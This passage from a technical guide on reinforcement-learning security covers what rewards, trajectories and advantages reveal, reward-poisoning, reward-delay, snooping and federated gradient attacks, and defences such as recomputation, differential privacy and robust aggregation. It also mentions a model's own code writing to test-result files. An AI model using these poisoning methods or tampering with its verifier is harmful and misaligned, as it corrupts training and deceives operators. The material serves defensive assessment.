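| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees all eight advantages learns which responses passed. Even one advantage reveals the success rate. For example, −0.58 means that this response failed and two of the other seven passed. Only zero is ambiguous, because it could mean that all eight passed or all eight failed.

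Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which would change 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.62 and −0.54. The first number is still three times the size of the second, so the attacker can tell there were three wrong responses for every correct one.

If rewards can take more than two values, the advantages show their order and relative spacing but not their scale. Rewards of 2, 5, 5 and 8 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the system uses a value network and an attacker has it, they can add the state's estimated value to the advantage to get the discounted return. For the corridor robot in cell 2, that was 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Gradients reveal less about the reward, because the reward affects them only through a single number.

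### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a 10-second detour to avoid passing a worker, but won't take a 15-second one. An observer who assumes that the reward depends only on time and on passing workers can infer that the penalty for passing a worker is equivalent to between 10 and 15 seconds of extra travel time.

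Without such assumptions, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

Another change that preserves the best policy is *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, note that it can speed up learning. The trainer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces each reward with

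r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potentials in the corridor are 0, 1 and 2 for cells 1 to 3, and 0 for the charger, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for going right from cells 1, 2 and 3 become 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The robot now loses a point when it reaches the charger, but going right is still the best move everywhere. In cell 3, for example, going right is worth −1 and going left −1.19. The difference of 0.19 is the same as under the original rewards, so watching the robot for longer wouldn't tell an observer which rewards the owner used.

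An attacker may not need the exact rewards, because a reward function that leads to the same behaviour is enough to train a similar policy in the same environment. In a new building, however, that function may lead to different behaviour.

### Recovering a language model's reward

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tried to recover the reward used to train two small language models. They first trained Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the models before this training, and fitted a new reward model to score the non-toxic outputs higher. This reward model was a single layer on top of the original model's internal representation of the text.

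The recovered reward models identified toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the abstract gives "up to 85%". New models trained with these reward models did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests.

The accuracy figures don't measure how closely the recovered reward matches the original. The recovered models can't have been exact copies, because they classified toxic text slightly better than the classifier that supplied the real rewards. In a simpler experiment with short sentences, Joselowitz and colleagues directly compared the rankings produced by the recovered and original rewards. They found a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship.

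The attacker in this study also knew what to look for, because the team sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting the reward. An outsider who didn't know what a company was rewarding would have a harder task. The short-sentence experiment offers a little evidence on this, because it had no toxic examples to compare against. Even so, 64% of the sentences that the recovered reward labelled non-toxic were non-toxic, compared with half of all the sentences.

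Inverse reinforcement learning can also help with auditing. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes it as a way to examine learned reward functions, which are otherwise hard to interpret.

### How small a false reward can be

An attacker who can change rewards can change the policy an agent learns. Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who sits between the environment and a Q-learning agent and can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ. The attacker knows the environment's rules and can see the agent's current Q-values. An Ape-X actor is in a similar position, since it handles the rewards and receives the current weights.

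Two thresholds describe what this attacker can do. The agent eventually learns the right policy despite the attack if

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap) / 2

where the gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. The attacker can force a chosen policy on the agent if

Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest gap to overturn) / 2

In the corridor, the smallest gap is in cell 1, where going right is worth 0.81 and going left into the wall and then right is worth 0.729. This gap of 0.081 gives a safe limit of about 0.004. To make the robot go left in cell 2, the attacker has to reverse a gap of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, and a limit above 0.162 is enough.

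With a limit of 0.17, Zhang and colleagues' attack would add about 0.09 to the reward for going left from cell 2, add 0.07 for returning to it, and subtract 0.09 for going right. Moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 is then worth 0.8185, compared with 0.8105 for going to the charger. These changes are smaller than the limit, so the threshold isn't tight, as Zhang and colleagues also found in their experiments.

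The test environment was a corridor of five cells, and the attacker's goal was to make the agent run into the wall at the far end. Over 100,000 steps, an attack with fixed changes of up to 0.2 left the agent without the attacker's target policy for 9,430 steps. An *adaptive* attack, which chose each change based on the current Q-values, needed only about 30 steps, but it was allowed changes of up to 1. At a limit of 0.1, adapting gave no advantage. At a high limit, the number of steps needed grew exponentially with the corridor's length for fixed attacks, but only linearly for adaptive ones.

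These results suggest designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the others. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help if the attacker can make changes ten times as large. A site could also reject any reward other than 0 or 1, which would catch a reward of 0.09. But Q-learning responds to the average reward, so an attacker could instead change 0 to 1 on a small share of moves.

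GRPO limits the effect of a very large false reward, because no advantage in a group of eight responses can exceed 2.65, but a false reward can still do a lot of damage. If all eight responses are wrong, changing one reward to 1 gives that wrong response the largest possible advantage. If the attacker reports a reward of 1,000 for one response, the other seven all get advantages of about −0.38, whether they were right or wrong.

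### Rewards in stored data

Offline training gives the attacker more time, because the rewards are already in a file or replay buffer. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) describes an experiment in which slight changes to the stored rewards led a simulated vehicle to a position the attacker chose.

When several agents learn from one dataset, attacking them all together can require much smaller changes to the rewards than attacking each one separately. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how an attacker can alter the rewards so that the action the attacker wants each agent to take is best for that agent, whatever the others do.

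### Delayed rewards

An attacker can also corrupt training by attaching a genuine reward to the wrong step. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an intruder who controls a robot's scheduler, the software that decides when each program runs. The intruder can read the memory but can't change the rewards themselves. The intruder can, however, delay a reward by up to a set number of steps by postponing the program that calculates it.

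Suppose the reward of 1 for reaching the charger in the corridor arrives one step late. It then counts as the reward for the first move of the next trip. If the agent starts that trip by moving left from cell 1 into the wall, the Q-function learns that hitting the wall earns a reward of 1.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a second Q-network to choose which stored reward to release at each step, and tested it against Q-learning agents in the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Reducing the agents' scores was easy, even with simple delays. Making the agents take particular actions was harder, but the attacks were still highly effective.

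The team then added timestamps that let the learner reject rewards arriving out of order. This limited the attacker to dropping rewards or shifting them later, but the attacks remained nearly as effective. Because checking the order is not enough, the program that calculates each reward needs to include the step number, so that the learner can match rewards to steps. The same applies to a language-model verifier that returns results after a delay, because an attacker could swap the rewards of two responses without inventing any.

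### One poisoned site in a federated system

In federated training, the coordinator never sees the rewards. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) studies an attacker who controls one participant's rewards. That participant might be malicious, or an honest site with a compromised sensor. The attacker sees only that participant's experience and the combined model, and doesn't know the environment's rules.

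The attacker's budget ε limits the distance between the true and false rewards in a sequence, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 100 steps changes each reward by 0.1. In each local training step, the attacker calculates how the policy's training objective depends on each reward, then changes the rewards in the direction that reduces the objective fastest.

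For actor-critic methods, where participants also share a value network (the critic), the attacker keeps two critics. It trains the *public* critic on the false rewards and sends it to the coordinator, and trains the *private* critic on the true rewards so that it can still estimate accurately which changes will do the most harm. The coordinator's broadcast overwrites only the public critic in each round, so the private critic's training accumulates.

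Ma and colleagues ran 200 rounds on simulated control tasks. With a budget of 1, one poisoned participant could harm a system of three or four participants, depending on the task. In Cart-Pole, the attack on one policy-gradient method worked with four participants but failed with five. With a budget of 100, a single participant could affect a system of 100. But in Cart-Pole the largest normal reward for a move is 1, so an honest site that checked the range of its own rewards should notice changes that large.

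A system of three warehouses is small enough to be at risk from the low-budget attack. The experiments used policy-based methods in which participants sent weights, so they don't show how well the attack would work against the warehouses' Q-network.

The team also tested a defence that gives less influence to participants whose updates look unreliable. It reduced the damage in Cart-Pole and two walking-robot tasks, but failed in the more complex HalfCheetah task. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, proposes giving each participant credit according to how well its policy performs. The coordinator then needs somewhere to test the policies, such as a simulated warehouse.

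### Environments that resist poisoning

In 2021, *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* found very little work on defences. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) was an early exception. Researchers have since proposed robust training methods and ways to detect false rewards.

Some environments also resist poisoning without a special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a list of features. Suppose three actions have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so an attacker cannot make it better than both using rewards that fit the linear model.

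One test calculates the largest margin by which an attacker can make the target policy outperform other policies without changing the rewards for following it. If the margin is positive, the agent deviates from the target less and less often, so the attacker needs to change rewards less often over time. Otherwise the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as training continues.

The team applied this test to linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The agent learned the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure. These results apply to the approximations and aren't guaranteed for the original tasks. An assessor can use the test to decide which target policies to try first, but shouldn't treat a prediction of failure as a defence.

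### Whether the bandit attack works on Gorila

In their 2024 survey, Supeksala and colleagues list a reward attack against Gorila that appears to be the one Liu and Shroff designed for bandits.

Suppose option 1 gives an average reward of 0.8 and option 2 gives 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to prefer option 2. The attacker keeps a running average of the true rewards for each option. Whenever the learner picks option 1, the attacker subtracts the estimated difference of 0.3 from the reward, plus a safety margin for errors in the two averages. The attacker doesn't change the rewards for option 2. After 100 observations of each option, with the noise level used in the experiments, the margin is about 0.11, so option 1 appears to give an average reward of only about 0.39.

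A good bandit learner soon stops choosing options that look worse, so the attacker rarely has to alter a reward. Liu and Shroff prove that the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the attack made three common algorithms choose the target option almost all the time.

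The attack doesn't transfer directly to Gorila, because the attacker compares immediate rewards, while Q-learning also counts future ones. In cell 2 of the corridor, left and right both earn an immediate reward of 0, so the attacker would estimate a difference of zero and subtract only the safety margin, which shrinks as observations accumulate. To make the robot go left by penalising only the move right from cell 2, the attacker would need a penalty of more than 0.9. With a smaller penalty, the robot still gains by going to the charger, and it has to pass through cell 2 to get there.

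Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identify the same difference between bandits and environments with states, so they analyse Q-values instead of immediate rewards. An attacker on Gorila would also have to analyse Q-values, as Zhang and colleagues' attacker does. Because game frames rarely repeat exactly, the attacker couldn't keep a separate average for each state and action and would need a neural network to estimate the Q-values.

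Limited access is another obstacle, since an intruder on one of 100 actors in Gorila's bundled mode could change only about 1% of the rewards. The proof that the attack needs little total change to the rewards also assumes a learner that makes few mistakes over time, which deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee. The survey's entry is therefore a reason to test reward poisoning on Gorila, preferably with an attack designed for Q-learning, but it isn't evidence that this particular attack works there. The attack would better suit a simple recommendation system, where each choice has no effect on the next.

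### Three questions about each reward

In the warehouses, a program on each site's computer might calculate the reward from the robot's position and collision sensor. The assessor lists everyone who can change the program, its settings or its inputs. A separate verifier needs the same check, including whether the model's own code can write to the files that contain the test results.

To find out who can read the reward, the assessor traces it through messages, replay buffers, logs and dashboards, and looks for advantages and value estimates in the same places. For a GRPO system, the assessor works out which responses passed from a sample of logged advantages, then checks the result against the verifier's records. Rollout workers usually don't need to see rewards if a central learner computes the gradient. If outsiders can query the verifier, the operator should limit the number of attempts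 per question.

To test how much the finished policy reveals about the reward, someone who doesn't know the reward can try to infer it from recorded behaviour. The assessor then scores the inferred reward in new situations where plausible objectives would lead to different choices, and compares it with a guess based on public information about the company.

If the reward depends only on the recorded transition, a second machine can recalculate a random sample of rewards. When 1% of the rewards are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false reward. This check also catches delayed rewards, because they no longer match their transitions. It can't catch a false sensor reading, since both machines would start from the same wrong state, or a poisoned response whose reward was calculated correctly.

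A coordinator that receives only gradients can't recompute the rewards, so each warehouse has to check its own, and the others have to trust the result. Human ratings are also hard to verify, though the operator can send some items to a second rater.

The assessor then trains several policies with altered rewards. One set of runs delays every reward by a step, and another changes one site's rewards by as much as the system's checks allow. If these policies are clearly worse than policies trained on unaltered rewards with the same random seeds, the checks are too weak.

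## Checking what intercepted states and trajectories give away

An IMPALA actor sends states and actions along with its rewards, so anyone who reads the message gets the private data directly. Espeholt and colleagues measured IMPALA at up to 250,000 frames a second, or about 62,500 steps a second, because each action lasted four frames. At that speed, an intruder who copied the learner's incoming traffic for one minute would get 3.75 million steps. A shared replay buffer keeps the same kind of data for longer.

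The harm from intercepted states depends on what they contain. Camera frames from a household robot may show faces and rooms. If a hospital trains a treatment policy, the states could be patients' blood pressure readings and the actions could be the doses they received. Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023) warn in *DPMAC* that messages between self-driving cars could reveal the owners' daily routines.

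An eavesdropper can draw a map from even the warehouse robots' 11 numbers. Suppose a robot's destination is 10 metres straight ahead, and the scanner shows a wall 3 metres to the left. In later states the destination is 9 metres away, then 8, while the left-hand distance stays at 3 metres and then jumps to 7. From that jump, the eavesdropper can tell where the wall ends. Repeating this for many trips would give the floor plan, without the long search Pan and colleagues needed to infer one from a policy.

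An intruder can reconstruct a trajectory from a replay buffer even if its transitions have been shuffled. Each transition's next state is the starting state of the one that originally followed it, so the intruder can restore the order by matching these states. Two different moments rarely have the same values for all 11 measurements, so false matches are rare.

### Private text and passwords in rollouts

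When a language-model agent runs commands, opens files or calls outside services, the results become part of its rollout. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* documentation warns that session records can include prompts, command output, screenshots, private code, passwords and personal data. Ordinary conversations can be sensitive too. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* notes that prompts in a widely used feedback dataset can resemble real questions about health, law or money.

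Credentials often get into this text by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons for agents. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found. A developer prints a key while checking a program, and the agent software copies everything the program prints into the model's input. An attacker could use 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. The study covers deployed agents, but in training the same output would go to the learner with the rest of the rollout.

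### Why removing names is not enough

*TrajLong* (2026) describes how a team prepared real agent sessions for training. The team replaced names, email addresses, file paths and internal domains, then used a language model to look for private information in what remained. It discarded every flagged trajectory in full, because the content of a task can be sensitive even without identifiers.

Sequences are especially hard to anonymise, because each step narrows down whom they could describe. The best-known measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location to the nearest phone mast and the time to the nearest hour. Four such points singled out 95% of the people.

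To name the person behind a singled-out record, the attacker still needs another source that shows where that person was at those times. For the warehouses, that source could be a staff rota, which may identify a worker if a robot follows them through every shift. Ma and colleagues similarly warn that others can link anonymised datasets on a server to outside data.

Readable actions can reveal private information even when the states are hidden. *adaPARL* (2023) considers systems that respond to a person, where the policy's actions depend on private facts such as the person's location or mental state. Suppose a heating controller turns the heat on 60% of the time when someone is home and 40% of the time when the house is empty, and both situations are equally common. An observer who sees the heat come on once can be 60% sure that someone is home. That rises to 77% after three independent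 "on" decisions while nothing else changes.

*adaPARL* limits this leak by training the policy to earn reward while keeping the *mutual information* between states and actions low, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language-model agents that shop and send messages. They train on pairs of situations that differ only in one private fact, and penalise the agent when an observer could tell from its behaviour which situation it was in. They report that this training removed leaks missed by checks for openly disclosed facts, and that the agents still completed their tasks.

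### Using intercepted data to disturb an agent

An eavesdropper can also use what they read to attack the policy. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an attacker who can't see the target agent's weights or use its environment, but can read some of the messages between the two and alter the frames the agent receives. The paper's real-world example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which chooses the actions.

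The attacker first trains a substitute network on the intercepted data, then calculates a small change to each frame:

x* = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the frame, J is the substitute's loss and ε limits the change to each pixel. With ε = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than 3% of the brightness range. The change raises the substitute's loss, and the attacker hopes it will also mislead the target.

The team attacked agents trained with deep Q-learning and PPO on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Their benchmark was a stronger attacker who could train a similar agent in the same game.

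| Messages the attacker reads | What the substitute learns to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States | The next frame | Usually weaker than the benchmark, but about equal in Breakout |
| States and rewards | Future reward | Generally needed larger changes to match the benchmark |
| States and actions | The agent's action | About equal to the benchmark in all four games |
| States, actions and rewards | Any of these, plus the best moments to attack | Did more damage than the same attack at random moments |

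Predicting the next frame works because the frame partly reveals the action. In Breakout, for example, the paddle's new position shows which way the agent moved it. Inkawhich and colleagues report significant losses of reward, averaged over ten episodes at each of five attack strengths, but give the losses only as graphs.

Small random changes to the frames badly affected ordinary agents. To check that the attack wasn't succeeding merely because of such noise, the team attacked only agents that had trained with it. The results are therefore better evidence that the substitute had learned something useful about the target.

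The attacker needs a lot of data. The team recorded 100,000 steps at a time, trained on each set for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If each iteration used one batch, 2.5 million iterations required more than five million recorded steps. Behzadan and Hsu fooled a much simpler Cart-Pole policy with only 5,000 steps.

The 2026 attack on robot controllers also built its substitute from recordings alone. It supports the general approach but doesn't confirm the more surprising result, that an attacker who sees only states can do serious damage. Encrypting the actions and rewards isn't enough if an attacker can still read and alter the camera feed.

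### Messages between cooperating agents

In some systems, agents send each other messages while they work. The messages are often lists of numbers that the agents learn to produce from their own observations, so a person can't easily see what they contain, but an opponent may still be able to use them. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that in a pursuit game with two agents on each team, the pursuers did worse when their prey could hear their messages.

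Language-model agents usually send each other text. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents in 1,000 scenarios involving private records. Messages between agents leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, while final outputs did in 27.2%. In one healthcare system, an agent sent a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent included the patient's complete medical record.

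They say that checking only final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. That figure is the difference between the 68.9% of runs with a leak in any of the three places they checked and the 27.2% with a leak in the output. The missed runs are about 61% of the runs with leaks.

The rates need some caution because they count any unnecessary sharing of data by an agent as a "leak", whether or not an attacker saw it. The paper gives two rules for what agents may share. One depends on the task, and the other, which would count more messages as leaks, forbids passing on any of the private fields. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

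Agents can also exchange their *key-value caches*, the intermediate results a language model stores for the text it has read. The receiving agent then doesn't have to process the same text. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a decoder to recover one agent's private input from the caches it shared. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

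They then trained the sending agent to transform its cache so that the decoder would fail but the other agent could still do its task. Attack success fell to between 22% and 26%, while task scores fell by one to four percentage points. Developers reproducing this should check the sign in the printed training formula, which rewards the sender for making reconstruction easier, although the text describes the opposite aim. Assessors should also train a new decoder on the transformed caches, since defeating one decoder doesn't show that the information is gone.

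### Reducing what others can read

The first step is to send less data. A warehouse, for example, can leave out any measurement that the policy doesn't use. For language-model agents, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes keeping credentials in a vault outside the model. The vault handles them when the agent calls a service, so they never enter the rollout.

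A system can leave out only so much data. *TraceLab* (2026) released records of coding sessions without the messages or tool text, keeping only lengths, times, token counts and pseudonyms. These records are enough to study server load, but a learner needs the text itself. Sending a network's intermediate features instead of an image does not always protect privacy. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) describes attacks outside reinforcement learning that reconstruct faces from such features.

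The next option is to compute the update at the site that holds the data. The trajectories then stay there, although someone may still be able to reconstruct them from the gradients. For the warehouses, this also takes more bandwidth, because a gradient is much larger than the 64 transitions used to compute it.

If the experience has to be sent to the learner, the operator should encrypt the whole message. The learner still decrypts it, so the operator also has to control access to the replay buffer, the logs and any debugging tools that display trajectories.

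Deleting data promptly limits what a later intruder can find. Ape-X's buffer covered only the last two to three minutes of play, but a backup of it could last for years. Copies are hard to recall once they leave the system. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* found one working key in 1,131 public datasets after someone had pasted it into a single ChatGPT conversation. The owner of a leaked key should cancel it, because deleting one copy leaves the others usable.

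### Adding noise before anything leaves the machine

The last option is for each participant to randomise its data before sending it. *Local differential privacy* limits how much the randomised message can reveal. For any two possible inputs, the probabilities of sending a given message can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. This limit is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 22,000 when ε = 10, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

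Zhao and colleagues explain the idea with a yes-or-no question. Suppose 1,000 robots report whether their aisle is blocked, and 300 aisles are. For ε = 1, each robot replaces its answer with a coin flip 54% of the time. On average, the server receives about 408 "yes" reports, which it can correct to 300 using the known coin-flip rate, with a standard error of about 30. With only three robots, the standard error would be about 1.7, making the estimate almost useless.

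Noise also protects a sequence of readings less well than a single reading. If a robot adds independent noise of about 1 metre to each scanner reading, someone who averages 100 readings of the same wall gets its position to within about 10 centimetres. So the operator has to set the noise level for the whole trajectory, which means adding much more noise to each step.

In *DPMAC*, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the messages between cooperating agents in three simulated tasks. With ε = 0.1 or 1, agents using two earlier communication methods performed worse than agents that didn't communicate. Agents using the paper's method, which learns messages that tolerate noise, did at least as well as those without communication in most cases. The privacy guarantee covers the messages but not the central training process, which uses all the agents' observations.

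*Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Ono and Takahashi, 2020) applies local privacy to A3C. Each agent plays one episode, computes a gradient, randomises it and sends it to the coordinator. The guarantee protects an agent's environment even if all the other agents collude against that agent.

Their more economical method projects the gradient onto a few random directions and randomises the sign of each result. At ε = 1 or 2 it uses only one direction, so each agent contributes little more than a single noisy "plus" or "minus". They tested it on Cart-Pole with a network of just 112 weights, running 20 trials per setting:

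| ε | Median submissions needed to reach the target score | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,709 | 100% |
| 5 | 2,657 | 90% |
| 2 | 7,549 | 95% |
| 1 | 25,227 | 85% |

At ε = 1, training needed about 15 times as many submissions as without noise. Weakening the privacy further didn't always help, and at ε = 10 the median number of submissions rose again to 11,218. The simpler method of adding noise to every gradient entry succeeded in all trials at ε = 5 and 10.

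Each submission came from a different agent, so the result at ε = 2 assumes thousands of participants. If the three warehouses split 7,549 submissions, each would send about 2,500, and every submission would get 1/2,500 of that warehouse's privacy budget. The noise would then be far larger than in the experiment, and it would affect a network with over 600 times as many weights. The experiment was also an easy test of learning across environments, since they differed only in gravity (9.7, 9.8 or 9.9). Ono and Takahashi treated the agents' scores as public, so the guarantee doesn't cover those either.

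Later theoretical work covers locally private learning with small tables of states and with linear models. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Shuffle Differential Privacy* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, in which a service shuffles participants' messages before the server receives them. This generally requires less noise than local privacy, but participants have to trust the service, and with only three warehouses, it has very few messages to shuffle.

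Encryption, short retention and strict access controls are more practical for the warehouses than local noise. To test these protections, the assessor runs a robot in a mock building, records everything an intruder could read at each point in the inventory, and asks someone who hasn't seen the building to draw its floor plan from the recordings. For a language-model agent, the assessor puts a fake password in a file the agent will open, then searches for it in the rollouts, logs and backups, first straight away and again after the deletion date.

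## Accepting updates and trajectories from untrusted participants

If a system averages what its participants send, one dishonest participant can be enough to ruin the policy for everyone.

Suppose the three warehouses have equal influence, and A and B send 0.2 and 0.3 for one entry of the gradient. If C honestly sends 0.25, the mean is 0.25. If C sends −5 instead, the mean is −1.5, so the weight moves six times as far, and in the opposite direction. C can produce any mean by choosing the right number.

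The median is harder to move. The median of −5, 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.2, and whatever C sends, it stays between 0.2 and 0.3. But this only helps if the honest sites roughly agree, and warehouses with different layouts may need opposite changes. If A sends −0.4 and B sends 0.5, C can send an ordinary number between them and that number becomes the median, so C chooses its sign. Two dishonest sites out of three could set the median to any value. The coordinator also has to see each update to compute the median, and secure aggregation hides individual updates.

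### False experience and cancelled learning

In *environment poisoning*, the attacker changes what an agent observes during training. The agent then computes its update by the normal rules, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify the gradient directly. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who buys a device that takes part in a federated system and feeds false signals to its sensors.

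In the paper's Cart-Pole experiments, attacks that made small changes to the rewards worked in systems of 4 to 100 participants, as long as the proportion of attackers stayed the same. Adding honest participants therefore helps only if the attacker can't add accounts at the same rate.

The paper's defence weights each participant by its policy's share of the total reward in the tests. Policies that score 180 and 20 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula fails when scores can be negative, because scores of 200 and −100 would give weights of 2 and −1.

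*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021) describes an attack, AdAMInG, that cancels what the other participants have learned. Participants send their weights, and the server returns an average. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the last average to work out what the others sent, then sends roughly the opposite.

Suppose there are four participants and the three honest ones have set a weight to 10. The attacker sends −10, so the average is 5. The honest participants train it up to 6, the attacker sends −10 again, and the average falls to 2. In the next round they reach 3, the attacker sends −6, and the average is 0.75. If the attacker does this to every weight until all are near zero, the policy rates every action about the same. The false weights are no larger in magnitude than the original honest ones, so a limit on magnitude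 wouldn't catch them.

In a test with four simulated drones, each in a different building, one attacker using AdAMInG reduced the average distance flown before a crash from 1,137 metres to 6 metres. Sending random weights, or a policy trained to do badly, had little effect. AdAMInG worked less well with more participants or a higher learning rate, because the honest participants then contributed more new learning in each round.

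Anwar and Raychowdhury's defence has participants test one another's policies, and the server communicates less often with participants whose policies do badly elsewhere. This restored the average flight to 1,042 metres. However, each warehouse would receive policies trained at the others, which might reveal their floor plans. A participant can also lie about the scores. The experiments covered an attacker who gave every policy a bad score, but not one who lied more selectively.

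### Filtering out false gradients

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, developed a filter for policy gradients called FedPG-BR. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Find the gradients that lie close to more than half of all the gradients received.
2. Average them, and pick the gradient nearest to that average.
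3. Keep every gradient within a set distance of the one picked, and average those.

The distance depends on σ, a limit on how far any one trajectory's gradient can be from the true gradient. If σ is correct and fewer than half of the participants are malicious, the filter keeps all the honest gradients, and any false gradient that gets through is within 3σ of the true one. The server then refines the policy with its own trajectories, so it must be honest and have access to the environment. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) describes a method that needs no central server.

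Fan and colleagues tested the filter with three malicious participants out of ten. Some sent random numbers, some acted at random, and some multiplied their gradients by −2.5. In a simulated running task, the policy did about as well as it did with ten honest participants. Attackers who knew the filter and aimed just inside its 3σ limit did only slight damage.

The filter assumes that all participants train in copies of the same environment. The warehouses' environments differ, so their honest gradients may be far apart. If the coordinator sets σ too low, the filter may discard honest gradients from the warehouse with the most unusual layout, and if σ is too high, it accepts more false ones. FedPG-BR also works only with a particular family of policy-gradient methods, whereas the warehouses use a Q-network.

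### Attacks that get past the filter

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces the *Normalized attack*, which is designed to change the direction of the combined update as much as possible. Earlier attacks tried to move the update as far as possible. If the honest update is (1, 0), changing it to (3, 0) still moves training in the right direction, while changing it to (0.7, 0.7) is a smaller move but turns the update by 45 degrees. Small turns in each round can add up to a much worse policy.

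With nine malicious participants out of 30, the attack reduced FedPG-BR's score in Cart-Pole from 500 to 101.4. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and could see everyone's updates. When they could see only their own, the score was 242.6. Taking the median of the updates didn't help in Lunar Lander, where the score fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

The proportion of attackers was the same as in Fan and colleagues' tests, so the filter's success in those tests depended on the kind of attack. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a result, because it limits the size of the gradient at the end of training but doesn't guarantee a good score.

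Fang and colleagues propose dividing participants into groups, each of which trains its own policy. The trained agent runs all the policies and takes the action that most of them choose. With five groups, FedPG-BR's Cart-Pole score returned to 500.

The proof covers at most two malicious participants, while the experiment had nine. In the worst case, one malicious participant controls its group's vote. If all five policies agree, two bad votes can't change the action, but three can. If the vote is already 3 to 2, one may be enough. The filtering within each group must have provided much of the protection in the experiment, since groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable. For the three warehouses, three groups would mean three policies, each trained in one building, which defeats the purpose of training together.

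*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) describes an attack that damaged both kinds of defence. A malicious participant first computes its honest update. It then finds states in which the policy only slightly favours one action over the others, and adds a push towards one fixed action in those states. Finally, it scales the result to the honest update's length and keeps each entry close to its usual range. The attack needs no information about other participants or the server's filter.

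In a Lunar Lander trial against FedPG-BR, the attack used about 5.7% of states and lowered the score by 148 points. Attacking the same number of randomly chosen states lowered it by 92, and attacking every state lowered it by only 37. In the main experiments, with ten malicious participants out of 30, FedPG-BR lost 288 points on its own and 219 with five voting groups. The voting proof covers at most two malicious participants, so these losses don't contradict it.

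The exact figures are uncertain because Zheng and Chen ran each setting only three times. In one setting, the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the unattacked one. Filtering didn't always help. In Cart-Pole without voting groups, FedPG-BR lost 114 points, while plain averaging lost fewer than two.

| Defence | Attackers covered by a guarantee | Attackers in the tests | What else it needs |
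|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each entry | Fewer than half, if honest updates are similar | 9 or 10 of 30 | Access to each update |
| FedPG-BR | Fewer than half | 3 of 10, 9 or 10 of 30 | A trusted server, one common environment and a correct σ |
| Five voting groups | At most 2 participants | 9, 10 or 12 of 30 | A robot that can run five policies |
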